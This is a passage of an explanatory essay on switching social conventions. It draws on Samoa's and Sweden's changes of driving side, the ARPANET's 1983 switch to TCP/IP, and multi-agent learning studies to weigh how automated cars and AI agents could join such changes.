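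Samoa is the most useful contrast because its change made most of its existing cars less suited to its roads. The government switched to driving on the left so that people could import cheap used cars from Japan, Australia and New Zealand, where people drive on the left and cars have the steering wheel on the right. But 14,541 of Samoa's 18,789 vehicles still had the wheel on the left. Opponents formed a group called People Against Switching Sides and argued in court that the law endangered their constitutional right to life.

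Ten days before the change, the Supreme Court of Samoa (2009) accepted that accidents would probably increase but not that deaths would. The judge noted that accidents and deaths had often moved in different directions from year to year. This was weak evidence, because Samoa had only about 19 road deaths a year (97 in five years), so chance alone could easily make deaths rise in a year when accidents fell. The government's expert argued more convincingly that lower speeds would make crashes less severe, even if there were more of them.

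The judgment also describes an increase in head-on collisions in Sweden and wrongly attributes it to the poor view from left-hand-drive cars when overtaking. Sweden's change in 1967 removed that problem, which Samoa's change was about to create.

Samoa had 248 days to prepare, far less time than Sweden. Transport Business' *Samoa switches sides* says the country cut speed limits by 10 mph; they had been 35 mph on open roads and 25 mph in Apia, the capital. On the morning of the switch, traffic in Apia stopped for ten minutes while vehicles changed sides. RNZ (2009) reported that people drove cautiously on the first day of a two-day public holiday, and that alcohol was restricted for three days.

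No crashes were reported on the day. Five days later, a bus on the wrong side of the road hit a 12-year-old boy and left him in a critical condition, according to the NZ Herald. Only 18 buses had doors on the correct side by then, so hundreds of people were stranded on their way to work and school.

Samoa's first five days were calm, even though its drivers had lost some of their view. This fits the idea that caution and low speeds matter most at first, since Samoa had both. But five days is very little evidence, because at the earlier death rate about three in four five-day periods would have passed without a death.

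Roesel's estimate gives a rough idea of how large an effect to expect. If a car with the wheel on the wrong side is 43% more dangerous, as a 30% reduction implies, Samoa's change would have raised the overall risk by about 21%. (Before the change, the other 4,248 vehicles had the wheel on the wrong side.) That increase would mean about four more deaths a year, which is roughly the normal random variation from year to year. Detecting it would take many years of records, and by then people would have replaced many of the cars.

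After one year, RNZ quoted a correspondent in Apia who blamed most of the accidents on careless driving rather than the change of sides, but gave no figures. ARRB's *10 years since the Samoan road switch* (2019) calls the change a success, also without figures. ARRB, an Australian research organisation, isn't an independent source, because its engineer testified for the government in the court case. At the time, its reviewers recommended monitoring crashes for at least six months, because they expected drivers to become less careful and police enforcement to slacken.

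### The changeovers that nobody counted

In all four changes, a government fixed one date for everybody, stopped the traffic, moved the signs and kept speeds low afterwards. No road had a period when some drivers were supposed to keep left and others right. Everyone on the road was a person who could learn the new rule, unlike a car with fixed software. None of the changes resulted from the accumulated mistakes that determine which convention is stochastically stable.

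They are also unusual cases. Iceland, Okinawa and Samoa are islands with no land border with a place that drives on the other side, and Sweden's change brought it into line with its neighbours. All four had governments able to close the roads and pay for the work. Baldwin pointed out that no country before Sweden had attempted the change with two million vehicles, or prepared for it so scientifically.

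Governments that expected serious trouble tended not to switch sides. Britain considered moving to the right in the late 1960s and decided it would be unsafe and too expensive. Rwanda studied a move to the left, which would have matched some of its neighbours, but stayed on the right because of the cost of converting its roads. The completed changes are therefore weak evidence of what would have happened in countries that judged the risk too high.

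Changes made in wartime or by decree left much less evidence about safety. Czechoslovakia had planned to switch later in 1939, but the German occupation brought the change forward. In the Philippines, American forces drove on the right during the Battle of Manila in 1945, and a presidential decree then made it the rule. Okinawa first switched in June 1945, in the last days of the battle for the island, when few people would have noticed a small rise in road accidents.

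Myanmar moved to the right in 1970, and its drivers now all follow the same convention. But many of its roads and most of its cars still suit driving on the left. Sweden's switch removed the mismatch between its cars and its roads in a morning, while Myanmar's mismatch has lasted for more than half a century.

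## How to change a convention safely when some agents are machines

Governments that switched the side of the road people drive on stopped traffic first, and all the drivers were human. A government planning such a change now might also have to switch several fleets of automated cars. It could do this in four ways.

| Way to change | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Drift: each agent switches when it likes | Mismatches that do little harm, and enough early switchers to pass the tipping share | Mismatches pile up, or the change stalls |
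| Set date: everyone switches at once | Agents who can all switch on the day and expect the others to | Some agents miss the date or never update |
| Separation: each convention has its own lanes or districts | Few meetings across the boundary | Traffic across the boundary grows |
| Knowing both: agents adapt to each partner | Cheap learning, and a way to tell partners apart | Agents misjudge a partner, or nobody drops the old convention |

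### Thirty-three days or one

Suppose a population drifts steadily from an old convention to a new one over 100 days, with 1% of its members switching each day. The mismatch rate, 2x(1 − x), climbs from zero to 50% on day 50 and then falls back to zero. Its average over the whole period is

∫₀¹ 2x(1 − x) dx = 1/3,

so a third of all meetings fail. That is as many failures as 33 days on which every meeting failed.

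Now suppose everyone switches on a set date, but people follow the old convention by mistake 5% of the time at first, and this rate halves every week. The mismatch rate starts at 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, and falls to 4.9% after a week. Over the whole period, the number of failures equals about one day's worth of interactions.

These numbers are invented, but even under much worse assumptions, switching on a set date would lose fewer meetings than the drift. If everybody chose at random on the first day and errors then halved weekly, the switch would lose 7.6 days' worth of meetings. If errors started at 5%, they would have to take nearly eight months to halve for the switch to lose as many meetings as the drift. Most of the advantage comes from speed. A steady drift loses a third of the meetings held while it lasts, so a three-day drift would also lose one day's worth.

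Agents that never switch can wipe out the advantage of changing on a set date. If 5% of the population are machines that never receive the new convention, 9.5% of meetings fail every day, and after about 350 days the switch on a set date has led to as many failed meetings as a gradual drift.

### Letting a convention drift

Conventions can drift without anyone organising the change, which is mostly how the meanings of words change. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, observed drift among 24 learning agents in a simulated field of 685 berry plants. The plants came in five colours, and an agent could change the colour of any unripe plant. The more plants shared a colour, the faster their berries ripened, so everyone would eat more if the whole field were one colour. But the agents had different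 favourite colours, and each earned 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other.

In one long run, 11 agents preferred red, and the other 13 were split among three smaller groups that preferred other colours. Each group began by planting its own colour. Then the agents that preferred blue started planting red, and later those that preferred yellow did too. Both groups switched to a colour they didn't prefer without an announcement or a leader.

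Drift did not reliably lead to the colour that suited the most agents. With four groups of equal size, the colour the researchers displayed most brightly won. When eight agents faced 16, the eight could pull the field towards their colour if they valued it highly enough. When the field started out entirely yellow, it stayed yellow even though every agent preferred red.

The agents were also slow to adapt. In another test, Köster and colleagues drew the 24 players for each game from a pool of 12 trained networks, so the most popular colour varied from game to game. The agents didn't learn to assess each new group and settle on the colour that suited it. They learned by habit, adjusting their behaviour a little after each experience without planning ahead. Agents like these can drift to a new convention, but they can't respond to an announcement that the convention will change on a set date.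 Some machines don't have this limitation. The programs that language models wrote for Hanabi followed a written convention as soon as the models had read a description of it.

### Paying some agents to go first

A planner can speed up a change of convention by paying some agents to switch early. In *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations*, Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi (2022) prove that a population is practically certain to settle eventually if all its agents are "coordinating" and revise their choices one at a time in random order. A coordinating agent comes to favour a choice only if someone has newly switched to it.

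In a coordination game, the theorem applies even when some agents copy successful neighbours and others calculate best replies, which makes it useful for populations of people and machines. But an agent that never changes also fits the definition, so the population may settle with both conventions still in use. Agents who prefer whatever is least common, such as drivers looking for the emptiest road, don't fit the definition, and a population of them may never settle.

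Sakhaei and colleagues also give a method for choosing whom to pay. It repeatedly looks for the payments that win the most switchers for the money. In a ring of ten shops where each will adopt a new payment system once at least one neighbour has, paying one shop is enough to convert all ten. If each shop waits for both neighbours, the planner has to pay every other shop, five in all. In either case, the payments can stop once everyone has switched, because each shop then has two neighbours on the new system.

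In simulations, the method did about as well as more specialised ones. But it minimises the planner's spending, not the number of meetings that fail during the change, so it suits payment systems better than rules about which side of the road to drive on. A single payment to an AI developer might also switch every copy of a product, which would make the developer a far better target for payment than any person.

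### Keeping the two conventions apart

Separation works by keeping the two groups from meeting. Suppose a city has ten districts, and every ten days everyone in one more district switches overnight. If 90% of meetings are between people from the same district and the rest are between people from anywhere in the city, the city loses 3.3 days' worth of meetings to mismatches between districts, a tenth of what it loses in the drift. It loses roughly another day's worth when people forget to switch.

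This benefit disappears as people travel more, which made the different rules in Italy's provinces dangerous. Lanes reserved for automated cars have a similar weakness, because every car eventually has to leave its lane. Automated cars can also influence drivers outside their lane. For example, people driving beside a lane of automated platoons followed the car ahead more closely.

Separation may also remove any reason to finish the change. In *Question*, part of an exchange between veterans of the early internet, Cerf (2020) recalls that the US National Security Agency used a modified version of an old network protocol for "quite a while" after most others had given it up. Another participant believed that separate military networks had done the same. They could because their computers had little need to communicate with outside systems.

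### Why a date works

The case for a set date rests on three premises:

1. Everyone knows that the convention will change on that date.
2. Everyone knows that the others know, and expects them to act on it.
3. Each person does best by following whichever convention most others follow.

Each person should therefore switch on the date. Expecting others to switch matters as much as knowing about the change. A driver who has heard about the change but thinks that only 40% of other drivers have should stay on the old side, because they would expect most oncoming cars to be there. If every driver thinks this way, nobody switches, even though everyone has heard. That is a good reason to print the announcement on milk cartons, where people can tell that their neighbours have seen it too.

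Nothing in these premises says that the new convention is better. A public date can move people to a worse one just as well.

### The ARPANET's New Year's Day

The best-documented case of machines changing a convention on a set date is from 1 January 1983, when the ARPANET, a computer network funded by the US Department of Defense, changed its protocol. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, and two computers must use the same one or go through a translator. The old protocol, NCP, was not suited to connecting the ARPANET with newer radio and satellite networks. TCP/IP replaced it, and the internet still uses TCP/IP today.

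Postel (1981), in *NCP/TCP transition plan*, set the date for the switch to TCP/IP and told every organisation on the network to start converting its computers by January 1982. Much of the work came before the plan. Russell (2009), in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, quotes Vint Cerf, one of the designers of TCP/IP, who had spent almost five years getting people to write versions of it for as many operating systems as possible.

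The managers also rehearsed the change on the live network. Feinler (1982) announced in *DoD Network Newsletter* that the switches carrying the messages would reject NCP traffic for four hours on 1 October, then for 24 hours on 15 November, 13 December and 14 December. Any computer without TCP/IP would be cut off. Cerf remembered two cut-offs, whose purpose was "to show we could do it". Sweden's planners had advised drivers not to practise early, but computers don't form habits, so a rehearsal could expose faults without creating new ones.

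On New Year's Day, Andrew Malis turned on the code he had written to block the old protocol. Malis (2023) recalls in *Memories of Flag Day?* that many computers were ready, but the phone calls soon started, and the list of exemptions grew for the first few days before it shrank. To get an exemption, a site had to justify it and provide a schedule for converting. By 13 January, Feinler's newsletter listed 44 exempted addresses, including one at the information centre that sent out the newsletter. Of these, 25 had until 1 February to convert, and the latest deadline was 1 May.

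A series of surveys gives a rough measure of progress. For *Who talks TCP?*, Smallberg (1982) used Telnet, a remote-login service, to try to connect over TCP to every address in the official directory. Smallberg repeated the test in January and February 1983.

| Date of survey | Addresses in directory | Accepted a connection | Switched off or unreachable | Accepted, as a share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
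| 7 December 1982 | 315 | 83 | 73 | 34% |
| 11 January 1983 | 323 | 171 | 75 | 69% |
| 22 February 1983 | 325 | 190 | 70 | 75% |

After years of encouragement, the number of successful connections doubled in the five weeks around the deadline. The remaining quarter were not all late to switch. btw.media's *the flag day that changed authority governance after tcp ip cutover* points out that the directory included computers on other networks, which the deadline did not apply to, and that a login can fail for many reasons.

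Participants remember the end of the conversion slightly differently. McKenzie (2020), in *Question*, writes that it was complete by June 1983, while Malis remembers very few NCP-only computers left by the end of the year. Bärwolff (2009), in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, objects to comparing the event to a change in which side of the road people drive on, because many sites missed the deadline. Craig Partridge, who arrived shortly afterwards, says in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition* that he had heard sites discovered on the day how badly their TCP worked. Some had so much trouble with mail that they sent all of it through another site.

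Bärwolff is right that the network didn't change overnight. Its managers could give a site four more months because a mismatch between two computers meant an undelivered message. A government moving traffic from the left to the right couldn't let some drivers keep left for another four months, because they could collide with everyone else.

Even so, the deadline seems to have mattered. Malis thinks NCP would have lasted much longer without enforcement. A participant quoted in *Correct name for early TCP/IP working group?* says the threat of disconnection was enough to motivate people, but credits the work done beforehand for making the change smooth.

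Enforcement also meant that site managers no longer had to guess what the others would do. Once the switches stopped carrying NCP messages, sites without an exemption gained nothing by matching on the old convention, so the tipping share fell to zero.

### Updates, versions and borders

All three premises become less certain when some of the drivers are machines.

An automated car acts on a date only if its maker has sent it the right software. With that software, the car is more reliable than a person because it doesn't slip back into an old habit. Suppose 30% of the cars in the earlier example are automated. If they all update on the night of the change, total failures fall from one day's worth of meetings to 0.7, because only people make mistakes. If the update arrives a week late, the total rises to 3.4 days' worth. That is still far better than the drift, but most of the failures happen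 within a single week, and on a fast road they would be crashes. It would be safer to keep a fleet parked until its maker can prove that every car has the update.

People also can't easily tell which convention the machines around them follow. A driver can't tell which software version an oncoming car is running, and one carmaker may doubt that another will be ready for the change. The ARPANET's managers dealt with a similar problem by publishing the list of exempted computers. A road authority could publish a list of the versions that had passed a test and keep cars running any other version off the road.

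A maker may not gain by complying, either. It pays for the new software, while much of the benefit goes to other road users, and it may sell the same car in countries that keep the old convention. A regulator can change this by withdrawing a fleet's permission to drive, much as the ARPANET's managers withdrew the old protocol. But a regulator has power only in its own territory, and the same software is used in many. This kind of control no longer works even for the internet. Kerner observes in *30 Years of TCP/IP Dominance Began with a Deadline* that the managers of 1983 could simply have declared a date for the move to IPv6, a newer version of the internet's addressing system, but today's network is so large that changing protocols takes many years.

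### Agents that know both conventions

An agent can avoid choosing between two conventions by learning both. Economists call conventions non-exclusive when this is possible. A meeting has to fail only when one party knows just the old convention and the other knows just the new one. If n is the share of the population that knows only the old convention and m is the share that knows only the new one, the mismatch rate is 2nm.

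Postel's plan for the ARPANET relied on this. Most computers were to run both protocols during 1982, and Postel sketched how their numbers might change. The last column below applies the formula 2nm to Postel's figures.

| Planned date | Both protocols | Old only | New only | Pairs unable to talk directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1982 | 20 | 178 | 2 | 2% |
| July 1982 | 95 | 90 | 40 | 14% |
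| September 1982 | 100 | 85 | 45 | 14% |
| December 1982 | 155 | 20 | 70 | 5% |
| 31 December 1982 | 170 | 0 | 80 | 0% |

If the first 200 computers had instead split evenly into old-only and new-only, half of all pairs would have been unable to communicate. Postel called these figures "rather speculative", and the exemptions showed that the last row was too optimistic. For pairs that couldn't communicate directly, the plan provided relays, which were computers that ran both protocols and passed messages between them.

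Learning both conventions takes effort. Let k be that effort per meeting, as a fraction of the value of a successful meeting, and let m be the share of partners who know only the new convention. Someone who knows only the old convention fails with those partners, and someone who knows both fails with none, so learning both is worthwhile when k is less than m. If 10% of the population are AI agents that know only the new convention and the rest are people who know only the old one, a person should learn the new convention only if k is less than 0.1, while an AI agent should learn the old one if k is less than 0.9. The minority therefore has the stronger reason to learn, and a developer can spread the effort of teaching an AI agent over all its copies.

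But an agent that knows both conventions still has to work out which one its partner uses. If it guesses wrong in a share q of meetings, knowing both is worthwhile only when k + q is less than m. If 1% of cars keep to the wrong side and an adaptable car misjudges 2% of the cars it meets, it will have twice as many mismatches as a car that always keeps to the usual side.

Computers on the ARPANET could look up their partners in the directory, where Postel had suggested listing the protocols each one supported, but the entries were often out of date. In January 1983, 51 of the 171 computers that accepted Smallberg's connection had entries that didn't list the protocol he used. By late February, only seven of 190 did. A directory is therefore least reliable in the middle of a change, when people need it most. A mail relay at the University of Delaware reduced this problem. Senders had to use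 the form of address that matched their own computer's protocol, but the relay would deliver a message even if the recipient's protocol was unknown or changing.

Agents that know both conventions can also keep the old one in use. If every AI agent can follow the human convention, m is zero, and no person gains by learning the new one. This is fine if the old convention works well. If the new one is better, people may need another reason to learn it. In Sandholm's stag hunt, learning both conventions led the population to the better one because two agents who knew it earned more by using it. The ARPANET's planners used computers that ran both protocols to prepare for the switchover date, then turned the old protocol off rather than rely on such gains.

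### Who decides that a new convention is better

People's opinions about a convention depend on what everyone else is doing, which helps explain why Swedes voted against driving on the right and then approved of it after the switch. The vote therefore doesn't prove that the left was better, nor does the later approval prove that parliament was entitled to overrule the voters. It would be more informative to ask people to compare a world in which everyone keeps left with one in which everyone keeps right, and then ask separately how much expense and risk they would accept to switch.

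Someone still has to act on the answers, and a central authority can set a date, enforce it and pay for the work. But it can also do this with little outside consultation. On the ARPANET, the office that managed the change also decided who got an exemption. As btw.media notes, it published the list of exemptions but not its reasons, and its notices mention no independent review. That may be acceptable for a defence network whose sponsor pays the bills, but it would be much harder to accept for public roads, which people can't avoid using.

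The opposing view is that most conventions don't need anyone's approval. Nobody voted on the meanings of words, and a committee that had to approve every new greeting or date format would do more harm than the occasional misunderstanding. If two conventions are equally good and people switch to the machines' version, they lose little once they have learned it, and the mismatches end.

This is persuasive for small matters, but drift is less neutral than it sounds. In Köster and colleagues' simulations, a brighter colour or a minority with strong tastes could settle the outcome. With machines, somebody at a company chooses the default behaviour, perhaps without noticing that it is a choice about a convention. If enough copies of the product then follow that default whatever people do, they can act as a committed minority and move everyone else to it, and the company has in effect made a public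 decision without having to defend it.

People moved in this way could lose several protections even if the new convention works. They have no chance to object beforehand or to ask who will bear the burden, which may fall mainly on those who learn slowly. Nobody has a duty to warn them, lower the speed limit or post volunteers at the crossings. They also can't easily go back, because once most of the population has switched, anyone who returns to the old convention alone fails to coordinate with most of those they meet.

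The case for a public decision is strongest where a mismatch can injure someone, or where the new convention suits the machines' owners better than it suits everyone else. A date format can probably change without one. But whether pedestrians or delivery robots step aside on a pavement should be decided publicly, even though each encounter is trivial, because otherwise people would give up a little room every day to someone else's machines.
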